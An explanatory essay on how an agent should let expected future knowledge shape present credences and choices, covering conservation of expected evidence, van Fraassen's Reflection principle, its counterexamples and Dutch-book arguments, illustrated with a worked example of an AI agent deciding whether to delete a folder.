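# How an AI agent should defer to knowledge it expects to acquire later

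## What it means to expect to know more later

In philosophy and economics, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and chooses actions based on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most agents expect to know more later than they do now. A doctor who has ordered a blood test expects a result, and a program that has sent its user a question expects an answer. The agent cannot use this information yet, but it knows the information is coming and often knows how reliable it will be. The problem is how far this expectation should shape what the agent believes and does now.

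The problem is hard because the agent knows its beliefs will change but not how. Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, starts from a remark by Michael Goldstein, who knows that his beliefs will change but cannot now describe how or why. Goldstein says the rules that make beliefs coherent still guide what he can say today about the change.

### Credence, evidence and choice

Those rules come from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, measured by a credence between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to action through prices, so an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim can accept paying $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. The connection is rough, since someone who hates gambling may turn down a good bet, but it shows why credences in a claim and its denial should sum to 1. An agent with credence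 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $105 for two bets, exactly one of which would return $100, and so would lose $5 whatever happened.

The credence an agent has before a piece of evidence arrives is its prior, and the credence it has afterwards is its posterior. The usual rule for getting from one to the other is conditionalization. In the form that the handbook chapter *Conditionalization* gives it, if E is everything the agent learns, then its new credence in any claim A should equal its old credence in A given E:

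new P(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

To do this, the agent can set its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Because the factor is the same for all of them, if the agent thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, it still does.

An agent can use its credences to choose between actions by calculating each action's expected utility. It puts a number on how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that number by its credence that the action will lead to the outcome, and adds up the results. On the standard view, it should take the action with the highest total.

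### The folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to free storage space, and the agent's credence that somebody still needs one large folder is 0.2. Deleting the folder is worth +10 if nobody needs it and −100 if somebody does. Moving it to an archive also frees the space and keeps the files, but requires an immediate, nonrefundable fee of 4, so archiving is worth 6 either way. The agent can also ask the folder's owner and wait a day for the reply. Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 1, and the agent can still delete or archive the folder afterwards. The owner's reply is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not somebody needs the folder.

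| Option | Nobody needs the folder (0.8) | Somebody needs it (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +10 | −100 |
| Archive now | +6 | +6 |
| Wait for the reply | −1, plus the value of the later choice | −1, plus the value of the later choice |

At a credence of 0.2, deleting now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The value of waiting depends on how the reply could change the agent's credence.

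Of 1,000 folders like this one, somebody would need 200. The owners of those 200 would reply "needed" 180 times and "not needed" 20 times. For the 800 folders nobody needs, the owners would reply "needed" 80 times and "not needed" 720 times. The agent should therefore expect "needed" with probability 0.26 and "not needed" with probability 0.74. Somebody needs 180 of the 260 folders that get a "needed" reply, so after that reply the agent's credence that somebody needs the folder becomes 180/260, or 69.2 percent. After "not needed", it becomes 20/740, or about 2.7 percent.

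A reply that is right 90 percent of the time leaves the agent only 69 percent sure that somebody needs the folder, because the agent began by thinking it four times as likely that nobody did. The reply "needed" is nine times as probable if somebody needs the folder as it is if nobody does, so odds of 1 to 4 become odds of 9 to 4. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates the same point with a medical test that gives the right answer 95 percent of the time for a condition that 1 person in 100 has. Somebody who tests positive still probably does not have the condition. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people overlook this.

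The agent must also conditionalize only on what it has learned, which is that the owner replied "needed". If it instead conditionalized on somebody needing the folder, which it has not learned, its credence in that would jump to 1. Sometimes the evidence itself is uncertain, as when an agent glimpses a cloth in poor light and cannot tell whether it is green or blue. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalized the rule for such cases. The agent works out a posterior for each possible color and averages them, weighting each by its confidence in that color after the glimpse.

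### Why the expected posterior equals the prior

The day before the reply, the agent can be certain that its credence will change from 0.2 to either 0.692 or 0.027 tomorrow. But weighted by their probabilities, these two values average to (0.26 × 0.692) + (0.74 × 0.027) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, its current credence.

The same holds for any numbers. Let H be the claim that somebody needs the folder, and E the arrival of the reply "needed". Either E happens or it does not, so

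P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)
= P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

The two conditional probabilities in the last line are the credences that a conditionalizing agent will hold after each reply. The whole line is therefore the agent's expected future credence, and it equals the present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* sets out this derivation, and Liang proves the result for any signal, however many values it can take. The result is usually called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. Intuitively, an agent that expects more information to push it, on balance, toward some view should already have moved toward that view.

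A fall in credence can still be more likely than a rise. The folder agent expects a 74% chance that its credence will fall by about 17 points and a 26% chance that it will rise by about 49. These possibilities offset each other (0.74 × 0.173 and 0.26 × 0.492 both come to 0.128), so the agent expects its credence to move by about 26 points on average, but expects no net change. In this sense, it can expect to change its mind without knowing in which direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, states the property more loosely, as a rule that rational agents cannot foresee which way their beliefs will move next. Strictly, the rule applies only to the net change, because an agent can know that one direction is more likely.

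Yudkowsky's example of reasoning that breaks the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers argued. The accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, since they held that witches put on a bold front. A judge who knows beforehand that either observation will make him more confident of her guilt has misjudged at least one of them.

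The martingale property places almost no limit on how much an agent will learn. A reply no better than a coin toss would leave the folder agent's credence at 0.2. An infallible reply would move it to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 with probability 0.8. Liang also gives the converse, that if the prior gives every possibility some weight, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some signal.

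This makes the property a weak test of whether an agent has learned anything. Suppose an agent tosses a coin overnight and moves its credence in H to 0.3 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Its expected credence is still 0.2, and an observer who saw only the credences could not distinguish it from an agent receiving weak but real evidence about H. Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can be represented as conditionalization exactly when the two are connected by a general form of Reflection. Reflection is van Fraassen's principle that one's credence, given that one's future credence will be r, should be r. A change like the coin-tosser's can be modeled as learning even though the agent has learned nothing about H.

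The difference lies in how the credences relate to the truth. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) explains that if a hypothesis is true, each new observation raises its posterior on average. In the folder case, the agent's average credence after the reply will be 0.63 if somebody needs the folder and 0.09 if nobody does. The agent does not know which average applies, and weighting the two by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.2 again, but it can still expect the reply to bring its credence closer to the truth. The coin-tosser's average is 0.2 whether or not somebody needs the folder.

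### Learning and mere change of belief

The derivation assumed that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will arrive, that the agent will identify it correctly, and that the agent will then conditionalize on it. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) concludes that an agent is required to let its expected future credence guide its present one only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Many changes of belief don't meet this condition. In one of Briggs's examples, due to David Christensen, a drug makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take the drug can predict tomorrow's credence very well, but the prediction is no evidence about whether they can fly.

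Forgetting is a more ordinary case. In William Talbott's example, a diner is eating spaghetti and knows that later she will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1, because she will have lost evidence. Conditionalization cannot produce this drop. As *Conditionalization* points out, once an agent has learned a claim with certainty, its credence in that claim stays at 1 whatever it learns next.

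Persuasion is harder to classify because it looks like evidence. Suppose a colleague who wants the disk space will write tomorrow that nobody needs the folder, whatever the facts. An agent that bears this in mind will stay at 0.2 after reading the message, since the message was equally probable either way. An agent that would drop to 0.03 after reading it can foresee a fall with no possible rise to offset it, so the martingale property fails. The cause doesn't have to be a drug or a deceiver. In Briggs's example, an agnostic considers enrolling at a university whose professors all hold that one may believe at will, and she expects to leave with a credence of 0.9 that God exists. Her standards would have changed, and her enrollment is not evidence for theism.

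The boundary is sometimes unclear. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) doubts that words planted by a hypnotist express the speaker's opinions at all. He finds it harder to say the same of a diner who, after an aperitif and a bottle or two of wine, is confident of being able to drive home.

Genuine learning also takes different forms. The folder agent could observe, by logging for a day whether any program opens the folder. It could ask the owner, but the answer would also depend on what the owner remembers and wants, so the agent would need credences about those too. Or it could reason for longer, since it may already have every script on the system but not have worked out that one of them reads from the folder at the end of each month.

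This kind of reasoning reduces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Conditionalization handles it badly because the ordinary rules of probability give every logical truth a credence of 1 from the start, so the agent can never discover one. A related difficulty, which *Conditionalization* credits to Clark Glymour, arises when a scientist finds that a hypothesis entails something observed long ago. This seems to support the hypothesis, but the observation already has a credence of 1, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. One response, taken in *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014), is to treat the learning process as a black box that turns present probabilities into future ones, and to require only that it never foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. That requirement alone implies a martingale principle for finite probability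 spaces.

### Deferring in belief and deferring in action

An agent can let later knowledge settle a choice or a belief. In van Fraassen's example, a weather forecaster issues one forecast at 6 p.m. and another at 8 a.m., using the night's data. A listener deciding whether to take an umbrella would normally rather wait for the morning forecast, and waiting is deference in action. A listener who can't wait uses the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. Deference in belief means treating the evening forecast as an estimate to be judged against the morning forecast.

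An agent can wait without deferring in belief, or defer in belief without waiting. If the folder agent writes to the owner and waits, it leaves the choice to its better-informed later self, but its credence stays at 0.2 in the meantime, because expecting a reply is no reason to change it. Suppose instead that a colleague has seen the owner's reply, and the agent learns only that the colleague, who shared its prior and updates correctly, now has a credence of 0.692. The agent can then defer in belief by adopting that credence, and act on it immediately.

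An agent that knows a better-informed credence can also adopt it without losing anything, whereas postponing a choice carries a delay cost, here 1. That cost has to be weighed against what an early choice would give up. Deletion is irreversible, so an agent that deletes today cannot use tomorrow's reply. Archiving is a hedge, meaning an action that does tolerably well however the uncertainty resolves, but it is not fully reversible either, since the fee of 4 cannot be recovered whatever the owner writes.

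### Kinds of evidence

Whether an agent should trust its future beliefs is a philosophical question, often argued through cases like Briggs's. For agents that meet certain assumptions, theorems can establish exactly when evidence is worth having before a decision. Economic models calculate the value of waiting when a choice is hard or impossible to undo. Researchers can use proofs and simulations to work out what a machine agent of a given design would do, including one that learns by reasoning.

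Only measurement can settle how trained models actually behave. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for the martingale property by checking whether a model's prior credence predicts the change that follows. For a Bayesian agent, the slope of that relationship is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* uses the same slope and counts a negative one as over-reaction. Much of the test's appeal is that it needs no answer key, but this also means it doesn't check whether credences are accurate, so the coin-tosser would pass it. Experiments on what models do, as opposed to what they believe, have to supply choices with known payoffs, like those in the folder example. Records of deployed agents involve real files, but nobody controlled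 the circumstances, and the agent's credence at the time is usually unknown.

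## Arguments for and against trusting one's future beliefs

Van Fraassen proposed Reflection in a 1984 article, "Belief and the Will". If P stands for an agent's present credences and Pt for the credences it will have at a later time t, then for any claim A and any number x,

P(A | Pt(A) = x) = x, provided the agent gives Pt(A) = x some probability.

The folder agent satisfies the formula. Its credence today that somebody needs the folder, given that its credence tomorrow will be 0.692, is also 0.692. An agent that satisfies the formula for every x also satisfies the martingale property.

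Van Fraassen later added a weaker principle, General Reflection, which requires an agent's present credence to lie within the range of credences it thinks it may later have. An agent that expects its credence to end up between 0.1 and 0.2 violates the principle if its credence is now 0.5. The principle also covers people whose opinions are too vague for an exact number, such as someone who thinks rain is between two and three times as likely as not.

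An agent can satisfy the weaker version and still distrust its later self completely. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and expects that tomorrow its credence will be either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. It also thinks A is 40 percent likely if it ends up at 0.6 and 60 percent likely if it ends up at 0.4, so it expects to move in the wrong direction. Its present credence lies inside the range and equals the average of the two possible later credences, but both of its conditional credences violate the 1984 formula.

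Van Fraassen closes this gap by applying the range rule to every quantity the agent can estimate, including the value of a bet. Consider a bet that is worth 1 − x if A is true and −x if A is false, and is called off unless the agent's later credence in A is x. If the later credence is x, the agent will then value the bet at x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x, which is zero. If it is anything else, the bet is off and its value is also zero. Since every later estimate the agent foresees is zero, its present estimate must be zero too, which requires P(A | Pt(A) = x) = x. The derivation assumes that the later self will know its own credence, an assumption critics later disputed.

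### The Dutch book

The 1984 argument for Reflection was a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. The agent makes these bets at different times. Suppose it has credence 0.5 that it will rain on Friday and is sure that its credence tomorrow will be 0.3. Today it considers $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains on Friday, so it buys one from a bookmaker. Tomorrow it will consider $30 fair, so it will sell the ticket back at that price and lose $20 whether or not it rains.

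Agents are rarely sure of their later credences, so the general argument needs three bets. Suppose the agent thinks it 50 percent likely that tomorrow its credence in rain will be 0.3, but its credence in rain conditional on that is 0.5. Today the bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The ticket costs $50, refundable unless tomorrow's credence is 0.3. They also bet $10 at even odds, and the agent wins if tomorrow's credence is 0.3. If it is, the bookmaker buys a second such ticket from the agent tomorrow for $30. The agent loses $10 overall whether or not tomorrow's credence is 0.3.

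| | Credence 0.3, rain | Credence 0.3, no rain | Any other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought today | +$50 | −$50 | 0 |
| Side bet | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Ticket sold tomorrow | −$70 | +$30 | no sale |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Each of these bets is fair by the agent's own credences when the bookmaker offers it. One reason the argument matters is that David Lewis had earlier used bets of the same form to argue for conditionalization. Briggs points out that if the argument fails for Reflection, it may also fail for conditionalization.

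By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on betting. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50 percent, although under the forecaster's own procedures any data that could arrive overnight will bring the figure below 20 percent. We can see that something is wrong with the evening forecast without considering bets. But this forecaster endorses the procedures that will produce the morning figure, whereas in the best-known counterexamples to Reflection the agent foresees a change in its beliefs that it does not endorse.

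### Ulysses, the drug and the magician

Ulysses believes that steering toward the Sirens' rocks would be disastrous. He also expects that once he hears their song he will believe it leads to peace and happiness. Reflection would require him to think now that this later belief, if he forms it, will probably be right. Instead he has his crew tie him to the mast. The assumption that his later self will reason well fails here.

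Van Fraassen answers that either a person is in control of her opinions and can stand behind them, or she has none. He imagines a scientist who is not a materialist. Her team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to accept materialism, and she knows that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks that if she is asked whether she expects to become a materialist, she should say that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is too strong for that, then whatever she says in five years will no longer express an opinion of hers, and Reflection does not apply to it.

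Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) challenges Reflection, the principle that one's current beliefs should agree with the beliefs one expects to hold later. Maher describes somebody who is sure that after ten drinks he will be unable to drive safely but will be sure that he can. The drinker seems to have an opinion when drunk, just a bad one. Van Fraassen (1984) had argued that violating Reflection undermines one's integrity, much as it would to say that one might promise to marry someone and then not do it. Maher thinks it is more like saying that one would be foolish to make the promise. The drinker declines to endorse his later opinion now but doesn't expect to act against it later, which is compatible with integrity.

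Christensen's flying drug breaks the same assumption, and Maher uses a similar drug to show that obeying Reflection would lead an agent to take a losing bet. A bookmaker pays $1 for a correct call on a fair coin and takes $2 for a wrong one, so an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 would expect to lose 50 cents on average and should not bet. A free and harmless drug would make the agent certain of heads or certain of tails, but the agent cannot predict which. An agent that satisfied Reflection would have to expect its drugged certainty to be correct, so it would expect to make $1 by taking the drug and betting, even though its call would be random and it would still lose 50 cents on average.

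Other influences distort belief but also carry information. In an example Briggs takes from Maher, an agent is 90 percent sure that its friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that the agent will become certain of whatever he says. The agent should treat what Persi says as evidence, but it should not assume in advance that its later certainty will be correct.

Briggs handles all these cases with two principles. The first, Qualified Reflection, applies van Fraassen's formula to agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Several pieces of evidence might bring such an agent's credence in A to x, and its present credence in A given any one of them is then also x. Its present credence in A, given that its future credence will be x, is an average of these, so it is x too. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows its present credences, that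 exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will arrive, and that the agent can be certain conditionalization is the right way to update.

Few agents can be certain of so much. For the rest, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

P(A | Pt(A) = x) = x − D,

where D is the average amount by which the agent expects x to exceed the credence its evidence will support. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrong. The evidence supports 0.95, so D is 0.05 and the agent discounts its future certainty by that much. With the flying drug, D is the entire difference between 0.99 and the agent's present credence, and subtracting it leaves the present credence unchanged.

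Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so any coherent agent satisfies it. It shows how to apply the discount D, but the agent still has to work out the size of D from what it knows about the drug or the magician. D can be zero even if the agent expects to misjudge its evidence. If it has no idea in which direction it will err, its expected errors may cancel. It then satisfies something like Reflection because it doesn't know how it will go wrong, which Briggs calls a lucky coincidence.

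*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) limits the Reflection principle to agents that regard their coming change of belief as rational. This is close to a view Huttegger attributes to Brian Skyrms, that Reflection distinguishes genuine learning from other changes of belief. Maher accepts that Reflection and learning are linked, but had already pointed out a problem with restricting the principle to learning. If learning means a change with a respectable cause, such as testimony, the counterexamples still apply, because a persuasive speaker who knows nothing can also change minds by testimony. If learning means any change that satisfies Reflection, the restricted principle is empty because nobody could violate it.

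Huttegger's argument from accuracy gives the restricted principle some content. A credence's error can be measured as the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that becomes certain of whatever Persi reports will be wrong 5 percent of the time, with an error of 1 each time, so its expected error is 0.05. If it instead planned to adopt a credence in heads of 0.95 after a report of heads and 0.05 after a report of tails, its expected error would be 0.0475. Huttegger proves more generally that whenever an agent's anticipated credences violate Reflection, it could increase its expected accuracy by adjusting them, without further information. An agent that can choose how it will update therefore has a reason to satisfy Reflection. Ulysses cannot choose how the song will affect him, so the argument gives him no reason to change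 his mind about the rocks.

### The forgotten dinner and Shangri-La

Talbott's diner will forget that she ate spaghetti tonight, but she makes no error in reasoning. Her later credence of 0.1 that she ate it fits the evidence she will have left. The assumption that she will still have her present evidence is false.

Van Fraassen suggests that someone who has forgotten what she ate on a particular day should have a definite opinion about how often she ate spaghetti, but a completely vague one about whether she ate it that day. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, so it cannot conflict with General Reflection. But this is hard to accept as a rule about forgetting, because knowing how often she eats spaghetti gives her a good reason to assign a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it on an arbitrary evening, and no obvious reason to assign no probability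 at all.

A better reply is to correct the later credence for what has been lost. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways to defer to an adviser. An agent treats the adviser as an expert if it adopts the adviser's credence as it stands. It treats the adviser as a guru if it adopts the credence the adviser would have after learning whatever the agent knows and the adviser does not. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should ask what she would say if she knew. For an agent and its later self, the rule becomes

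P(A | the later credences are P′) = P′(A | X),

where X is the evidence the agent has now and will have lost by then. The diner's later self would be almost certain about the spaghetti if somebody could give her back tonight's experience of eating it, so the diner should be almost certain now.

Unlike a rule that simply exempts forgetful agents, Elga's rule lets them use what they will learn later. Suppose the folder agent has a log showing that a script opened the folder last month. Such an entry is four times as likely if somebody needs the folder, so it raises the agent's credence that somebody does from 0.2 to 0.5 (odds of 1:4 to 1:1). The system will erase the log tonight and the agent will forget it, but the owner's reply will arrive tomorrow.

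| Owner's reply | Probability today | Later credence without the log | Later credence with the log restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Needed" | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.9 |
| "Not needed" | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.1 |

The credences the agent will actually have average about 0.36, so it would be ignoring the log if it moved to that figure now. The corrected credences average 0.5, which is its current credence. (The calculation assumes that the reply and the log entry are independent given whether somebody needs the folder.) *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) instead adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavorable changes.

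Arntzenius's Shangri-La case is stranger because the traveler need not forget anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take her to the city by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. She is now on the mountain path and can see where she is, so her credence that she is going by the mountains is 1. Once she arrives, she will still remember the mountains, but her credence will drop to 0.5 because she will know that she would have the same memories if she had gone by the sea.

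Nobody has tampered with her memory, and the drop in her credence seems reasonable. Yet an agent that conditionalizes never lowers a credence of 1. The case violates the assumption that evidence settling a question now will still settle it later. Briggs groups it with the spaghetti case because the traveler expects to doubt memories she in fact has. Elga's formula also gives the right answer here if X includes her present view of the mountains, since her later self would be certain of the route if she could take that view as given.

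### Losing track of the time

A person can also lose information just by waiting. In another of Elga's examples, a passenger without a watch is 50 percent confident that a train will ever come, and is certain that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she will have seen no train and will be unsure whether the hour has passed, so her confidence will have fallen to, say, 40 percent.

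For example, suppose that, going only by how long the wait feels, she will think it one-third likely that the hour is already up. If it is up, no train is coming. If it is not, the train still has a 0.5 chance of coming, so the probability that it will come later is 0.5 × 2/3, or 1/3. The probability that the hour is up and the train has already come is 0.5 × 1/3, or 1/6, but she can rule this out because she has seen no train. That leaves 5/6, so her probability that the train will come is 1/3 divided by 5/6, or 0.4.

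She knows at the start that in 55 minutes her credence will be 0.4, and she is right to stay at 0.5 now. Her later self will have reasoned well but lost track of the time, so restoring lost facts about the world would not be enough. Elga's remedy is to ask what her later self would believe if she supposed that exactly 55 minutes had passed. On that supposition, the absence of a train is not evidence, and her credence returns to 0.5.

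The standard mathematics of learning cannot represent this kind of change, because it treats evidence as ruling out ways the world might be, and the passenger is uncertain about where she is within a world. Huttegger sets aside the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known related case, for a similar reason. Elga mentions the view that the change of belief in that problem also comes from losing information about the time.

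### What the Dutch book shows

If the diner and the passenger are reasonable, then the fact that a bookmaker can take all their money cannot prove them irrational. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

Maher thinks that a sensible agent would refuse the first bet. If it is sure it will sell the rain ticket back for $30 tomorrow, buying it for $50 today means a certain loss of $20. Refusing doesn't show that the agent's credence in rain is below 0.5, because somebody who owes tax on winnings but cannot deduct losses would also turn down an even bet on rain at a credence of 0.5. And if the agent is unsure whether the bookmaker will come back tomorrow, a loss is possible but not certain. Briggs finds Skyrms's later reply to this objection compelling and accepts that the bets form a Dutch book.

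Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt. A person who believes both a claim and its denial is incoherent, since both beliefs can't be true in any possible world, but a person who only suspects that she believes both is self-doubting, and her suspicion might well be correct. To tell them apart, Briggs holds an agent's bets fixed and asks how they would do in every possible world, including worlds where its credences are different. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose in all of these worlds, and only self-doubting if they lose just in the worlds where its credences would lead it to make them.

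In the three-bet example, if the agent's credence tomorrow turns out to be 0.4, the bookmaker never buys the second ticket and the agent loses $10. But the two bets it made would have won $60 in a world where its credence was 0.3 and it rained, so they do not lose in every world. The bets offered to an agent that fails to conditionalize do lose in every world where it has received the relevant evidence, assuming it cannot mistake that evidence. Briggs concludes that violating conditionalization is incoherent, whereas violating Reflection is a form of self-doubt. This self-doubt is justified whenever an agent has grounds to expect that it will fail to conditionalize, as Ulysses does.

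Christensen had proposed a simpler diagnosis, that a conflict between beliefs held at different times is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* builds a general theory on a similar idea, treating a person at two times much like two different people. The theory conflicts with conditionalization as well as with Reflection. Briggs replies that drawing inferences and making plans requires more coherence between a person's earlier and later selves than there is between two strangers. Huttegger accepts that the Dutch book correctly shows that Ulysses expects to change his beliefs irrationally, but holds that nothing follows about whether he should alter the beliefs he has now.

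Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that the agent faces a sure loss. The third bet depends on the bookmaker knowing the agent's credence tomorrow. If it is 0.3 but the bookmaker takes it to be 0.4, the sale never happens, and the agent wins $60 if it rains. One could reply that the agent will know its own credence and that the bookmaker may know whatever the agent knows, but Rescorla thinks people are often wrong about their own credences too. His example is a defense attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he is not confident of it.

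Rescorla then allows both the agent and the bookmaker to become certain of something false. In this setting, an agent that updates by any rule other than conditionalization can still suffer a sure loss, while an agent that conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms cannot, whether or not it satisfies Reflection. The result covers cases in which the agent becomes certain of one proposition from a set of exclusive alternatives, so it does not apply to forgetting.

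The protection this gives depends on how well an agent can learn its own credences. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes an agent with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. The agent will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but will learn nothing and stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Its expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which violates Reflection. An agent that knew its own credences could infer from still being at 0.5 that the coin had landed tails. This agent can't make that inference because, after tails, it can't tell whether its credence in heads is 0.5 or 1.

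Zollman and Dorst compare it with an unstable agent, which always knows its credences but will come to take seriously a possibility it now rules out, namely that the coin has landed heads and left it uncertain. They put both agents through three kinds of betting:

- The agent posts prices, and the bookmaker chooses which side to take.
- The bookmaker offers bets one at a time and can adapt to the agent's responses.
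- The bookmaker fixes every offer in advance.

The unstable agent can face a sure loss in all three cases. The agent that does not know its own credences avoids a sure loss in the third. In the other two, its prices or refusals reveal its credence to it. It then either ignores this evidence and loses, or uses it to infer that the coin landed tails and stops violating Reflection.

Such violations can therefore last only if the link between an agent's credences and its actions is unreliable, for example because its judgments are noisy. Zollman and Dorst leave open which betting set-up is a fair test for such an agent, but they point out that it would gain nothing by forcing itself to satisfy Reflection. It could do so by staying at 0.5 whatever happened, but then it would not learn that the coin had landed heads.

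### A future self that doubts itself

The coin case belongs to a larger class in which Reflection fails even though the later self is better informed. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls a source modest if it is not certain that its opinions are the ones that deserve deference. A later self that is unsure of its own credences is modest in this sense.

No agent can fully obey Reflection toward a source that might be modest, meaning uncertain of its own credences. Suppose the source might have a set of credences, S, that includes a credence of only 0.7 that the source has S. Reflection requires the agent to adopt all of S, including that 0.7, on the supposition that the source has S. But on that supposition, the agent's credence that the source has S must be 1, not 0.7.

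One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the credences the source would have if it learned what its own credences were. This removes the contradiction but is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues describe a source that gives a credence of 0.8 to a when b is true, and 0.8 to b when a is true. An agent that gives a and b equal credence knows that this source always favors the wrong answer. Yet the source would be certain of the right answer if it learned its own credences, so the agent counts as deferring to it under New Reflection.

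Their own proposal is Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number c,

the agent's estimate of X, given that the source's estimate of X is at least c, should itself be at least c.

A claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate of a claim is the credence in it. The rule also limits estimates from above, because a high estimate of −X is a low estimate of X. The source that always leans towards the wrong answer fails the rule, because an agent that learns the source's credence in a is at least 0.8 should conclude that a is false and have credence 0 in it.

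Total Trust does not require the agent to copy the source's number. Suppose the folder agent consults a knowledgeable but overcautious colleague, who always gives one of two credences that somebody needs a folder. Out of 1,000 folders like this one, the results would be:

| Colleague's credence | Folders | Folders somebody needs | Agent's credence after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 160 | 0.8 |
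| 0.1 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |

If the colleague says 0.6, the agent should move to 0.8, and if the colleague says 0.1, it should move to 0.05. The agent's estimate never matches the colleague's, but it always moves at least that far in the same direction. If somebody needed only 100 of the first 200 folders, the agent would move only to 0.5 on hearing 0.6. That falls short of the colleague's estimate, so the agent would no longer trust the colleague.

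The agent trusts this colleague only about whether somebody needs the folder. That trust doesn't extend to bets that also depend on which number the colleague gives, because the agent knows how to improve on both numbers. Dorst and colleagues show that if a source knows its own credences and the agent trusts it about everything, the agent must satisfy Reflection. An agent can therefore trust a source without copying its credences when the trust is limited to certain questions or when the source is unsure of its own credences.

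The coin agent shows the second. If it learns that its later credence in heads is at least 0.5, it stays at 0.5, because that will be so however the coin lands. If it learns that its later credence is above 0.5, it can infer heads and moves to 1, and if it learns that its later credence is no more than 0.5, it can infer tails and moves to 0. Its credence respects every threshold, and the same holds for its estimate of any other quantity that depends on the coin. The agent would fail a martingale test, but its later self will either know the answer or be no worse off than it is now. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust amounts to preferring to let the source make any decision on one's behalf.

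### When to adopt an expected future credence

An agent should adopt its expected future credence in a claim if it is confident that its later self will still have today's evidence, know what time it is, reason well from true new evidence, and know its own credences. It need not be certain of all this. Briggs shows that the less distortion an agent expects, the closer its present credence should be to its expected future credence.

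| What the agent doubts about its later self | What it should do with the later credence |
|---|---|
| That it will still have today's evidence | Add the missing evidence and adopt the result |
| That it will know the time | Adopt the credence it would have on being told the time |
| That it will reason well from true evidence | Subtract the expected distortion |
| That it will know its own credences | Treat the credence as a threshold, as in Total Trust |

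For example, if the folder agent foresees that the colleague who wants the disk space will persuade it to lower its probability from 0.20 to 0.03, the expected distortion is 0.03 − 0.20 = −0.17. Subtracting this distortion from 0.03 gives 0.20 again, so the agent should ignore the change.

Trust can also depend on what the later self comes to believe. Elga would trust a forecaster who is confident that it will snow, but would think that one who is confident that it will rain eggplants has probably gone mad. The same reasoning applies to an agent's own later opinions.

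An agent can easily claim an exemption too quickly. In an example that Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has made a groundbreaking discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects the coming evidence against her hypothesis to be sound and expects to respond to it properly, she should lower her credence now, because none of the doubts in the table applies to her. Expecting evidence is different from having it, but that difference doesn't justify staying confident until the evidence arrives.

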